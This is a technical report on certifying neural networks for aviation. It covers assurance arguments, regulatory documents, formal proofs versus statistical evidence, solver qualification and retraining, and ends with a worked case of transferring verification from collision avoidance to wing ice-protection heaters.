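Paul and colleagues worked out how to make assurance arguments for neural networks, using the runway alignment system as their test case. Each argument consists of a claim and a set of premises, and the developer has to support every premise with evidence. The claims cover the network and the filter in front of it, and developers can certify the rest of the system under existing standards.

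The premises for intent are that the requirements are correct, complete and verifiable, that the training data suit the operating conditions, and that the filter keeps out images the network was not trained for. The example requirements in the study would not satisfy these premises because they set no limit on the error in the angle.

To show that the network is correct, its qualification is kept logically separate from the team that develops it, and each uses its own data. If the developers knew the qualification images, they could fit the network to them. The study allows an exception when the qualification data cover the operating conditions completely. A lookup table does this for a collision avoidance system that rounds every encounter to a grid point, but no set of runway images could cover every landing condition.

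Innocuity is difficult to show for a neural network because an inspector can't identify and remove the parts that serve no requirement, as they could with ordinary software. Paul and colleagues therefore have the developer list every failure condition of the network and mitigate each one with a requirement on either the network and its filter or the equipment that receives the output. They argue that if every failure condition has a mitigation, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm.

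That conclusion depends on the list being complete, which they acknowledge is hard to prove. For example, the study's alarm would miss an error that all three networks share. A reviewer might accept the innocuity argument only because he or she had not thought of such an error.

Unlike EASA's current guidance, the method does not exclude DAL A. It also leaves the choice of evidence to the developer, which makes it adaptable but gives the authority more to judge in each case.

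### What binds an applicant in December 2026

| Document | Force | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Existing airworthiness regulations | Binding | In force |
| EU AI Act | Binding; reaches aircraft through EASA's rules | In force since August 2024, with obligations phased in |
| DO-178C | An accepted means of compliance | In use |
| Issue Paper or Certification Review Item | Applies to the projects or equipment it covers | The FAA has approved one for the cruise-altitude network |
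| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Published in March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Comments closed on 12 August 2026; EASA still labels it "Proposed" |
| First EASA rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 | None until adopted | Published on 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026; EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to Ryan |
| Second EASA rule proposal | None | Still to come in September 2026 |
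| ED-324/ARP6983 | None until an authority recognises it | Draft; EUROCAE aims to publish on 31 December 2026 |
| Overarching Properties study by Paul and colleagues | Research; explicitly not FAA policy | Published in July 2026 |
| CoDANN II, ForMuLA and MLEAP | Research | Published |

An applicant today has to agree on a method with the authority before producing most of the evidence. An engineer who spends a year proving properties the authority never asked for may have to start again.

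### What each type of evidence can support

In the 2023 ForMuLA project, EASA and Collins Aerospace examined which of EASA's objectives formal methods could help meet. According to EASA's summary, these methods can assess a network's stability, its robustness, and whether it behaves as intended.

The test case was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. Cofer lists stability, robustness and monotonicity among the properties the team checked. The team used statistics rather than proofs to assess data quality. Maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground, so the project did not test whether EASA would accept a proof for a function that controls an aircraft in flight. EASA also warns in its summary that the tools need to handle larger networks.

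*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) defines evidence as a product of the development work together with a statement about it that someone can verify. For example, a solver's log becomes evidence when the engineer adds a statement such as "no intruder in this region receives 'clear of conflict'" and shows why that matters to a requirement.

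The four main types of evidence support different claims:

| Evidence | What it can support | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Stability, robustness or intended behaviour for every input in a region; with a cell-by-cell error bound, generalisation as well | That the property and region are the right ones |
| Test on independent data | Measured performance, and a statistical bound on the error | That there are no rare errors |
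| Retraining record | Which data, settings and software produced this network, and whether the test data stayed separate | That the network behaves safely |
| Monitor | That the system can handle certain network failures, and that inputs in flight resemble the test data | That the network meets its own requirements |

A monitor also supports the test results. A statistical bound from daytime images does not cover an approach at night, so Cima and colleagues consider it essential to check that the inputs come from the expected distribution before relying on a performance guarantee for new data. If the monitor misses unfamiliar images, the statistical claim becomes weaker too.

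Proofs and tests work best together when each shows something the other doesn't. A stability proof shows that the alignment network's estimate can move only so far, and tests show how accurate the estimate is to begin with. Neither would show that the runway in the picture is the right one, so the system would need an independent check of the aircraft's position.

### Qualifying the solver

A proof also depends on the program that produced it. DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, sets out how to show that a software tool is trustworthy enough for its job. A tool needs qualification if it automates or replaces a required step and nobody checks its output. DO-330 has five qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The level depends on what a mistake by the tool could do. For DAL A software, the levels are:

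| Use of the tool | Effect of a mistake | Level |
|---|---|---|
| It produces part of the airborne software | It could put an error into the aircraft | TQL-1 |
| It automates one check, and the developer uses the result to justify dropping others | It could miss an error that the dropped checks would have found | TQL-4 |
| It automates one check | It could miss an error | TQL-5 |

A solver would normally be in the last row, but it would move up to the middle row if the engineer argued that a proof made other tests unnecessary.

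Training software produces the weights, so it appears to need qualification at TQL-1. That would be a huge task, because researchers update the common training programs constantly and none of them was written for aviation. EASA prefers applicants to verify the finished network and rely as little as possible on the training environment. The evidence then depends more on the solver and the tests.

To qualify a solver, the engineer would write down exactly what it has to do and test it on networks with known answers. The tests should include networks whose counterexamples are hard to find, and cases so close to the limit that rounding could change the result. The qualification covers one version of the solver and one way of using it.

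The engineer can also avoid much of this work by having the solver write out its proofs for a simpler program to check, because then only the simpler program has to be qualified. EASA (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI-based tools, which may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. For instance, an AI program that labels runway images might not need it if people check every label.

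### The checked network and the installed one

The solver usually analyses the network as it came out of training, but the aircraft runs a converted copy. The two can differ for several reasons:

- **Reduced precision.** The converted copy may store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32 to save memory and time.
- **Rounding.** Computer arithmetic depends on the order of operations. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1.
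- **Compiler and hardware.** A compiler may reorder a sum to make it faster, and a graphics processor may split it between many small processors.
- **Image preparation.** The aircraft's software may crop or shrink the camera image differently from the training software.

A small change to a network can invalidate a proof about it. After the first repair of the heater network in the retraining section, both output weights were 0.75 and the highest power was exactly 1.5, the limit. If the aircraft's computer could store weights only in steps of 0.2, each 0.75 would be rounded to 0.8, and the power could reach 1.6.

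With 8 bits, the steps are much finer. If the 256 available values are spread evenly from −1 to 1, rounding changes a weight by at most about 0.004. The two hidden outputs never add up to more than 2, so the power can change by at most:

0.004 × 2 = 0.008

If an engineer had lowered the weights a little further and proved a limit of 1.49, the 0.01 margin would let them know that the installed network stays below 1.5. The original weights and the 1.5 limit leave no margin.

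A collision avoidance network needs a margin between its scores so that rounding does not change its advisory. If rounding can change each score by up to e, the advisory cannot change as long as the best score differs from the next best by more than 2e. If the gap is smaller, the installed network may give a different advisory, and in a closed loop a single changed advisory can lead to a completely different flight path.

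Checking the installed network directly is better still. Some solvers can analyse the rounded weights and simpler arithmetic that the aircraft uses. If a system rounds encounters to a grid, the engineer can run the installed software on every grid point. HorizontalCAS has about 2.15 million grid points, which would take 36 minutes at a millisecond each. Any list of stored corrections should come from this run, because a list made with the original network could miss errors introduced during conversion.

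For a camera network, the engineer can run the same images through both versions and compare the outputs. This would reveal a mistake in image preparation, but it cannot bound the difference between the outputs for images outside the sample. Paul and colleagues require checks against the qualification data after training and optimisation, and again on the aircraft's computer or a suitable substitute. They also want images prepared the same way during development, qualification and flight.

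If the installed computer's hardware or software platform changes after approval, EASA's guidance requires an analysis of which objectives the change affects, even if the network's weights stay the same.

### Approving a retrained network

Suppose an airline reports that an approved runway network performs poorly on wet runways, and the developer retrains it with more wet-weather images. Agogino and colleagues treat the result as a new static model that replaces the old one. The approval of the old network does not automatically cover it, but the developer does not have to start from nothing:

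| Evidence | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| Hazard assessment and requirements | Confirm that they still apply |
| Training data | Verify the new images and check that the full set still covers the domain |
| Proofs, including closed-loop proofs | Repeat all of them |
| Performance tests | Repeat them, with unused test data for the conditions that prompted the change |
| Solver qualification | Keep it if the version and use are the same |
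| Code that runs the network | Keep the evidence if the network's structure and the code are the same |
| Tests on the aircraft's computer | Repeat them with the new weights |
| Monitor limits and stored corrections | Calculate them again |

This assumes that wet runways were already part of the operational design domain. To add night landings to a daytime system, the developer would also have to change the hazard assessment, the requirements and the regions in every property.

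The retraining record makes the review much shorter, because without it nobody can rule out other changes. If the record shows that the developer added 5,000 images and changed nothing else, the authority can concentrate on those images and the repeated checks.

### Should the authority require a proof?

The working group behind ED-324 has not agreed on guidance for DAL A and B, so the evidence that a highly critical network should need is still undecided. In *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov expects formal methods to play a large role. Kirov's employer, Collins Aerospace, has invested in these methods.

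Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue for statistical evidence. They propose that the authority first set an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs. A program called RoMA then makes small random changes to an input, records the network's highest score for a wrong answer each time, and fits a normal distribution to those scores. From this distribution, it calculates the probability that a wrong answer will score above a threshold. On ACAS Xu networks, the results differed from the exact values by less than 1%. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

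Estimating a network's failure rate by random sampling suits aviation in one respect, because the safety rules already tolerate some risk. If a network fails only on an input that would come up once in a trillion flights, that single counterexample is a poor reason to reject it. Random sampling also works on networks of any size, including the large camera networks about which solvers can prove very little.

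A catastrophic failure condition has to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. RoMA avoids this by extrapolating from a normal curve fitted to sampled scores. On a normal curve, a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average, but 10,000 samples usually reach only about four, so they cannot show whether the curve still fits further out, where the rare failures are. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow a normal distribution.

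Their extension to whole categories of input has a similar problem. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average without assuming a particular distribution. With 95% confidence, the number of samples needed for a margin of t is about:

n = 1.84 ÷ t²

A margin of error of one percentage point takes about 18,400 samples, while one in a billion would take nearly two billion billion. Close agreement with the exact values on ACAS Xu is encouraging for failure rates large enough to measure, but it is not evidence about rates as small as one in a billion.

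Two of their objections to proofs are also weaker in aviation than elsewhere. They argue that solvers cannot handle more than a few thousand neurons, but solvers have since proved some properties of far larger networks. They also object that a solver needs access to the weights, but an aircraft developer has them, and an authority can require access as a condition of approval.

The better objection to requiring proofs is that a developer can satisfy the rule with a useless one. Proving the ten original ACAS Xu properties did not rule out collisions, and some of the image proofs covered only changes smaller than one shade of grey. A rule that required only "a formal proof" would encourage developers to choose properties that are easy to prove.

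An authority still seems to have little reason to accept less than a proof at DAL A or B for networks with few inputs. Solvers can now check such networks in seconds, and Bak and Tran's search found, within a minute, collisions that random simulation would rarely have encountered. The requirement should state the hazard the proof must rule out and the assumptions about pilots, sensors and other aircraft.

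A camera network is different because no one can specify the set of images it will see. Requiring a full proof would therefore amount to a ban, and statistical tests cannot demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion. A developer could combine proofs of stability with statistical tests and an independent fallback, so that the network's failure alone would not be catastrophic. Until someone shows that this combination works, the present exclusion of DAL A and B is reasonable for landing systems that depend on a camera network.

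## Moving the method to another function, with ice protection as the worked case

Suppose a company has finished the safety case for a collision avoidance network and now wants a network to control wing heaters. It already has a solver, properties, proofs, training data and a safety argument accepted by the authority. Some of these will save a lot of work on the heater network, but others would be dangerous to reuse.

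### A procedure for deciding what transfers

The engineer starts by comparing the two functions on five points:

| Point of comparison | What a difference affects |
|---|---|
| Input type | Which solvers will work, and how to describe the input region |
| Reference answer | Whether a property can demand an exact match or needs a tolerance |
| Physical response | The closed-loop model, and how long a wrong output takes to do harm |
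| Failure condition | The requirement, its probability target and the assurance level |
| Fallback | What a monitor can switch to, and how quickly |

The engineer then lists every tool, property, dataset, proof and argument from the old project, along with what each one depends on. An item is reusable if nothing it depends on has changed, and adaptable if its form still works with new numbers or a new physical model. The engineer has to redo anything calculated or collected specifically for the old network or hazard.

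A solver depends only on mathematics and its own code, so the engineer can reuse it for any network it can read. The engineer can adapt a property that forbids a certain output in a certain region by substituting a new output and region. A proof depends on one set of weights, so the engineer has to redo it for the new network.

### Three jobs within ice protection

A network could do three jobs in ice protection. A detector reports whether ice is forming now. A predictor calculates where ice would form, or how warm the wing would be, in given conditions. A heater controller decides how much heat to apply. Each job also has its own property to verify. A detector must not take too long to report ice, a predictor must not classify an icy surface as clean, and a controller must not set the heat too low.

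Nearly all the published networks are detectors or predictors. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published formal proof about any aircraft icing network. The closest work may be outside aviation. *Verification of Neural Networks Meets PLC Code* (2023) lists properties for a network intended to control cooling equipment at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, and compares ways of checking them. It leaves finding a safe network to future research.

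### Detecting ice

The graphene panel that Farina and colleagues built takes a temperature reading about every 0.2 seconds. Freezing water warms the panel by 0.8 to 2 °C for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the models check groups of five consecutive readings for this rise. The researchers used a camera to confirm when ice was present.

The study describes the system's predictions as accurate, but the two models it recommends, nearest neighbours and a decision tree, scored only 60% and 62%. The study calls these figures precision in one place and accuracy in another. If they are precision, about four in ten alarms were false, and the figures don't show how much ice the models missed. The small neural network had the highest accuracy but a worse balance between false alarms and missed ice.

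Even these results may be optimistic. Successive groups share four of their five readings, so a random split would put near-copies of the training data in the test set. The printed accuracy formula counts missed ice twice and omits the readings that the model correctly classified as ice-free. The researchers also had trouble managing the heating and keeping the temperature measurements consistent.

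A detector like this would still be easy to check formally, because it has only five inputs. If t<sub>1</sub> to t<sub>5</sub> are the readings, one property might be:

if t<sub>5</sub> − t<sub>1</sub> ≥ 0.8, then the network reports ice

The condition is linear, so a solver could use it directly. But the heater also warms the panel, and a network with this property might register that warming as more ice. The engineer would need to check the detector and heater together.

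Another approach is to infer ice from how the aircraft flies. *UAV Icing*, by Løw-Hansen, Hann and colleagues, surveys 81 papers on ice detection and describes a method by Deiler and Fezans that compares the aircraft's energy with what its speed, height and engine thrust should produce. For example, suppose a 20-tonne aircraft flying at a steady 100 metres per second should climb at 5 metres per second but climbs at only 4. It is losing about 196 kilowatts, equivalent to nearly 2,000 newtons of extra drag. Dents, worn engines or a wrong weight estimate can also explain such a shortfall, so the software has to account for how much aircraft of the same type normally vary.

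The German Aerospace Center (DLR) developed software of this kind for SENS4ICE, an EU project that also tested ten types of ice sensor. Mobility Engineering Technology's *German Researchers Develop New Approach to Detecting Ice Accumulation in Flight* describes it as a monitoring algorithm and does not mention a neural network. In 2023, two aircraft made 30 flights for the project and spent more than 14 hours in icing, including over two and a half hours among large drops. These data are valuable because such conditions are rare and hard to forecast. But if a detector worked for two and a half hours without failing, that would only show, at 95% confidence, that it fails no more than about once an hour.

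Performance monitoring could provide an independent check on a heater network, since it uses different measurements. It would react late, though, because ice has to slow the aircraft before the software can detect the ice.

### Predicting where ice will form

Arizmendi and colleagues wanted to replace a simulation that takes about 20 minutes for a single wing section. The simulation calculates the airflow, follows 50,000 drops and records where they land. It assumes that every drop freezes on impact.

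Precision is the share of predicted ice that is real, and recall is the share of real ice that the model finds. Averaged over the wing surface, their models scored as follows:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Single decision tree | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Ordinary neural network for each point | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Convolutional network for each point | 0.44 | 0.46 |
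| One ordinary network for all points | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| One convolutional network for all points | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The networks missed more than half of the ice. They were trained on only 1,000 examples, and the ordinary network had just two hidden layers of ten units, so a better design might do much better. The researchers concluded that neural networks were not worth the effort for this problem.

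Before transferring a verification method, an engineer should ask whether the new function needs a neural network. A single decision tree divides the inputs into boxes and gives one answer in each. The tree used here has a depth of nine, so it has at most 512 boxes, and an engineer could check them all without a neural network solver. Even the best model in the table missed about a sixth of the ice, so none is good enough to decide alone which parts of a wing to leave unheated.

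The data also cover a narrower range of conditions than a real aircraft would need. The drops are no larger than 0.05 millimetres, which excludes freezing drizzle and rain. Near 0 °C, some of the water flows along the wing before it freezes, and the simulation leaves this out. The researchers also chose each input independently, so the data can include an aircraft flying at 80% of the speed of sound in sea-level air. Liu proposes to solve this problem with a convex hull of realistic inputs, which should transfer well from other aircraft networks to this one.

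### Predicting the temperature of a heated wing

Ben Braiek, Reid and Khomh (2022) come closest to a full cycle of checking and retraining in *Physics-Guided Adversarial Machine Learning for Aircraft Systems Simulation*. Working with the aircraft maker Bombardier, they trained a network to predict the skin temperature at two points on a wing heated by hot air from the engines. It takes eight inputs, such as airspeed, altitude and the temperature and pressure of the hot air, and has hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 ReLUs. Engineers use models like this during design, so the network does not control a heater in flight.

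Only 90 flight measurements were available, because a pilot may have to fly steadily for tens of minutes to obtain one. The engineers therefore wrote rules based on physics. When the system is on, hotter supply air, higher supply pressure or warmer outside air should never make the skin colder, and flying faster should never make it warmer. Another rule was that tiny input changes should have only a small effect.

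A search program started from each flight measurement, changed the inputs in the directions a rule allowed, and looked for predictions that moved the wrong way by more than a tolerance. It discarded impossible combinations of speed, altitude and temperature. The researchers then retrained the network with a penalty for these violations. For a rule that says the temperature should rise, the penalty is:

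(max(tolerance, old prediction − new prediction) − tolerance)²

If the tolerance is 1 °C and the prediction falls from 20 °C to 17 °C, the penalty is (3 − 1)² = 4. A fall of half a degree has no penalty. The tolerance matters because flight measurements are noisy, and without it the search found many trivial violations.

The researchers tried three search methods: random sampling, a genetic algorithm that combines and mutates promising inputs, and a "swarm" of test inputs that move towards the worst violations found so far. They report these results:

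| Search method | Violations before | Violations after | Error at first sensor | Error at second sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 509 | 0 | 4.1 → 4.7 °C | 7.5 → 7.9 °C |
| Genetic | 459 | 4 | 4.1 → 4.0 °C | 7.5 → 7.2 °C |
| Swarm | 20,545 | 18 | 4.1 → 4.4 °C | 7.5 → 6.8 °C |

The zero in the first row is weak evidence because random sampling can miss most violations. It found only 509 in a network where the swarm found over 20,000. The researchers retrained the network on violations near the training flights and tested it on violations near other flights, which is good practice. But they appear to have retested only violations they had already found, so a new search of the retrained network could find others.

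The same method reduced accuracy more in a second network, which predicts an aircraft's angle of attack. Retraining with the swarm's examples removed about 85% of the violations but doubled the typical error from 0.5 to 1 degree. Bombardier's engineers said they might still prefer the retrained version for some work because it followed the physics more closely.

A solver could probably check the anti-icing network's rules the same way as the monotonicity properties that Urban illustrates, using two copies of the network with 448 ReLUs each. Proving the rules would not reduce the network's temperature errors of 4 to 8 °C, which are too large to determine whether a wing is just above freezing. The inputs also don't include the amount of water in the cloud, so the network cannot distinguish a dry wing from a wet one.

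### A constructed heater example

The numbers in this example are invented because no published network both controls heater power and has a proof. A network sets the heat for the front of a wing in air at −15 °C and must keep the skin at +2 °C or warmer. The wing loses 150 watts per square metre for each degree it is warmer than the air, and warming the water that hits it takes another 800 watts per square metre.

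The water load depends on the aircraft's speed and the amount of water in the cloud. *Digital Twin-Driven Design of an Ice Prediction Model* (Serino, Dagna and colleagues, 2025) uses the local collection efficiency, which is the fraction of the water in the oncoming air that hits a given point. With an efficiency of 0.5, a cloud containing 0.25 grams of water per cubic metre and a speed of 90 metres per second, each square metre of surface collects 11.25 grams of water a second. Warming a gram of water by 17 degrees takes about 71 joules, so the load is about 800 watts per square metre. The example keeps this load fixed, although it would be slightly smaller on a colder wing.

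The heater therefore needs:

150 × (2 − (−15)) + 800 = 3,350 W/m²

The property is that the network asks for at least 3,350 for every input in the region. A solver proves a lower bound of only 3,100, which would permit a skin temperature of:

(3,100 − 800)/150 − 15 ≈ 0.3 °C

This is above freezing but below the requirement, so the check fails. The bound may be loose, so the engineer runs a complete verifier, which finds an input for which the network actually outputs 3,100. The training data have few examples of wet clouds at this temperature, so the engineer adds more and retrains the network.

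The second check also covers the other temperatures. At −16 °C the heater needs 3,500:

| | Original network | After first retraining | After second retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest heat at −15 °C (needs 3,350) | 3,100, **fails** | 3,420, passes | 3,430, passes |
| Coldest skin at −15 °C | 0.3 °C | 2.5 °C | 2.5 °C |
| Lowest heat at −16 °C (needs 3,500) | 3,520, passes | 3,440, **fails** | 3,560, passes |
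| Coldest skin at −16 °C | 2.1 °C | 1.6 °C | 2.4 °C |

The first retraining fixed one temperature and broke the next, so the engineer needed another round.

The final proof depends on the heat balance being right. If the wing loses 165 watts per degree instead of the assumed 150, then 3,430 watts of heat keeps the skin at only 0.9 °C. Retraining would not reveal the error, because the training data and the property use the same wrong number. The engineer would have to measure the heat loss in an icing tunnel or in flight.

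#### Slow thermal response

Once the wing is warm, a proof about single decisions is enough to show that it will stay warm. At +2 °C, the wing loses 3,350 watts per square metre. If the network never commands less than that and the heater delivers the power at once, the skin cannot cool below +2 °C. The taxiing rule described earlier works the same way.

The proof does not cover a wing that starts cold. If C is the heat needed to warm a square metre of skin by one degree, then:

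C × (rate of warming) = heater power − 150 × (skin temperature − air temperature) − 800

Serino and colleagues assume a metal skin 3 millimetres thick. If it is aluminium, C is about 7,300 joules. A wing that enters the cloud at −15 °C would then warm up as follows:

| Heat, W/m² | Time to reach 0 °C | Time to reach +2 °C | Final temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,430 | 94 s | 170 s | 2.5 °C |
| 4,000 | 59 s | 78 s | 6.3 °C |
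| 5,000 | 37 s | 45 s | 13 °C |

With the verified network alone, the wing would stay below freezing for a minute and a half. In that time, 11.25 grams of water a second is enough to form just over a millimetre of ice. These times ignore the heat that water gives off as it freezes and takes up as it melts, so a real analysis would need a better model. The engineer could require the heater to start before the aircraft enters the cloud, or to run at full power until the skin reaches +2 °C.

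#### Falling back to full heat

Suppose the heater's maximum is 5,000 watts per square metre, and a monitor turns it up to that level whenever the skin falls below 1 °C. If the network's output suddenly dropped to zero, the skin would cool by nearly half a degree per second, falling from 2.5 °C to freezing in about six seconds. It would reach freezing only about two seconds after the monitor's alarm. Other faults would allow more time. A false alarm mainly wastes power, so this monitor can be more sensitive than one that makes an aircraft abandon its landing.

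Full heat also has to be available. If the heated area is 3 square metres, the network normally uses about 10 kilowatts and full heat takes 15:

| Power available | Heat per square metre | Coldest air in which the skin stays at +2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 15 kW | 5,000 W | −26 °C |
| 12 kW | 4,000 W | −19.3 °C |
| 7.5 kW | 2,500 W | −9.3 °C |

If a generator failure leaves only 7.5 kilowatts, the fallback cannot protect the wing at −15 °C, and the crew has to leave the cloud. The hazard assessment therefore has to consider a network error together with a generator failure. On the ground, little air moves over the wing and full heat could damage it, so the system needs to prevent the fallback from switching on.

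Even at full power, the heater would not dry the wing, because evaporating 11.25 grams of water a second takes about 28,000 watts per square metre, more than five times the heater's maximum. The engineer therefore also needs a property that rules out the runback ice described earlier.

### What transfers from collision avoidance

The table below gives the result of the procedure for the heater and for a landing network that reads camera images:

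| Item from the collision avoidance project | Heater control | Landing by camera |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | Reusable | Reusable for small networks; larger ones may need a different solver |
| Solver qualification | Reusable for the same version and use | Reusable for the same version and use |
| Form of the properties | Adaptable: require a minimum heat | Adaptable: limit the error near each chosen image |
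| Input regions | Redo | Redo |
| Lookup table and stored corrections | Redo, using simulations | Redo with another method; no table can list every image |
| Training and test data | Redo | Redo |
| Proofs about the network | Redo | Redo |
| Closed-loop method | Adaptable: use the heat balance | Adaptable: add a model of the camera |
| Closed-loop proof | Redo | Redo |
| Retraining procedure | Adaptable: take correct outputs from physics | Adaptable: search with a simulator |
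| Hazard assessment | Redo | Redo |
| Fallback | Redo | Redo |
| Structure of the safety argument | Adaptable | Adaptable |

The most important thing lost in moving the method to the heater is the lookup table, because no accepted table lists the correct heat for every icing condition. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier certification argument for ACAS Xu that counts full agreement with its lookup table as an exhaustive check of the requirements. Most of that argument's structure could carry over to the heater, except this step.

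A company could make a table by simulation. With five inputs and ten values of each, the ice-location problem has 100,000 cases. At 20 minutes per case, the simulations would take 3.8 years on one computer, or two weeks on 100. The aircraft might then be able to carry the table instead of a network. Either way, the table would repeat any mistake in the simulation, so the company would still have to compare the table with real ice.

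For landing, most of the extra work comes from the input type, such as building the camera model that Santa Cruz and Shoukry needed. Fremont and colleagues applied the cycle of finding failures, diagnosing them and retraining to a camera network, but did not finish with a proof. The equations of motion are simpler than in collision avoidance, but the engineer needs a different fallback once a go-around is no longer possible.

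A function's name can be misleading about which technical methods suit its network. The Boeing network that decides whether to reject a landing takes eight numbers as input, so the methods from ACAS Xu suit it far better than they suit a network that processes landing-camera images. The heater network's inputs are also closer to those of ACAS Xu, even though it does not steer the aircraft.

### One verifier on several functions

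Checking a heater network and a collision avoidance network with the same solver doesn't by itself justify equal confidence in both, because the solver may finish its checks on one and not the other. Kouvaros and colleagues used Venus on both the landing-rejection network and an image classifier. It finished every check of the landing-rejection network in under a second but often ran out of time on the image classifier.

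The proofs also meant different things. For the landing network, Venus showed that all 50 safe encounters it checked stayed below the rejection threshold in every region tried, so small changes to those encounters would not cause a needless go-around. The image classifier had an overall error rate of about 30%, and the researchers checked only images it had classified correctly. Proving that its answer for one of those images is stable does not reduce that error rate.

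The heater example has the same problem, even though the solver had no difficulty with it. The solver's first bound of 3,100 was correct, but the wing needed 3,350. Only the heat balance and the hazard assessment could show that the bound was too low, and neither came from the collision avoidance project.

The company can reuse its evidence that the solver gives correct answers, provided the new network uses the same kinds of layer and arithmetic. It can also reuse advice on where proofs fit into a safety case. EASA presents the findings of its project with Collins Aerospace as applying to machine learning in general.

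If someone finds a bug in a shared solver, every proof it produced becomes doubtful, for the heater as well as for collision avoidance. A company that uses one solver for several functions therefore has more reason to repeat its most important proofs with a second solver.
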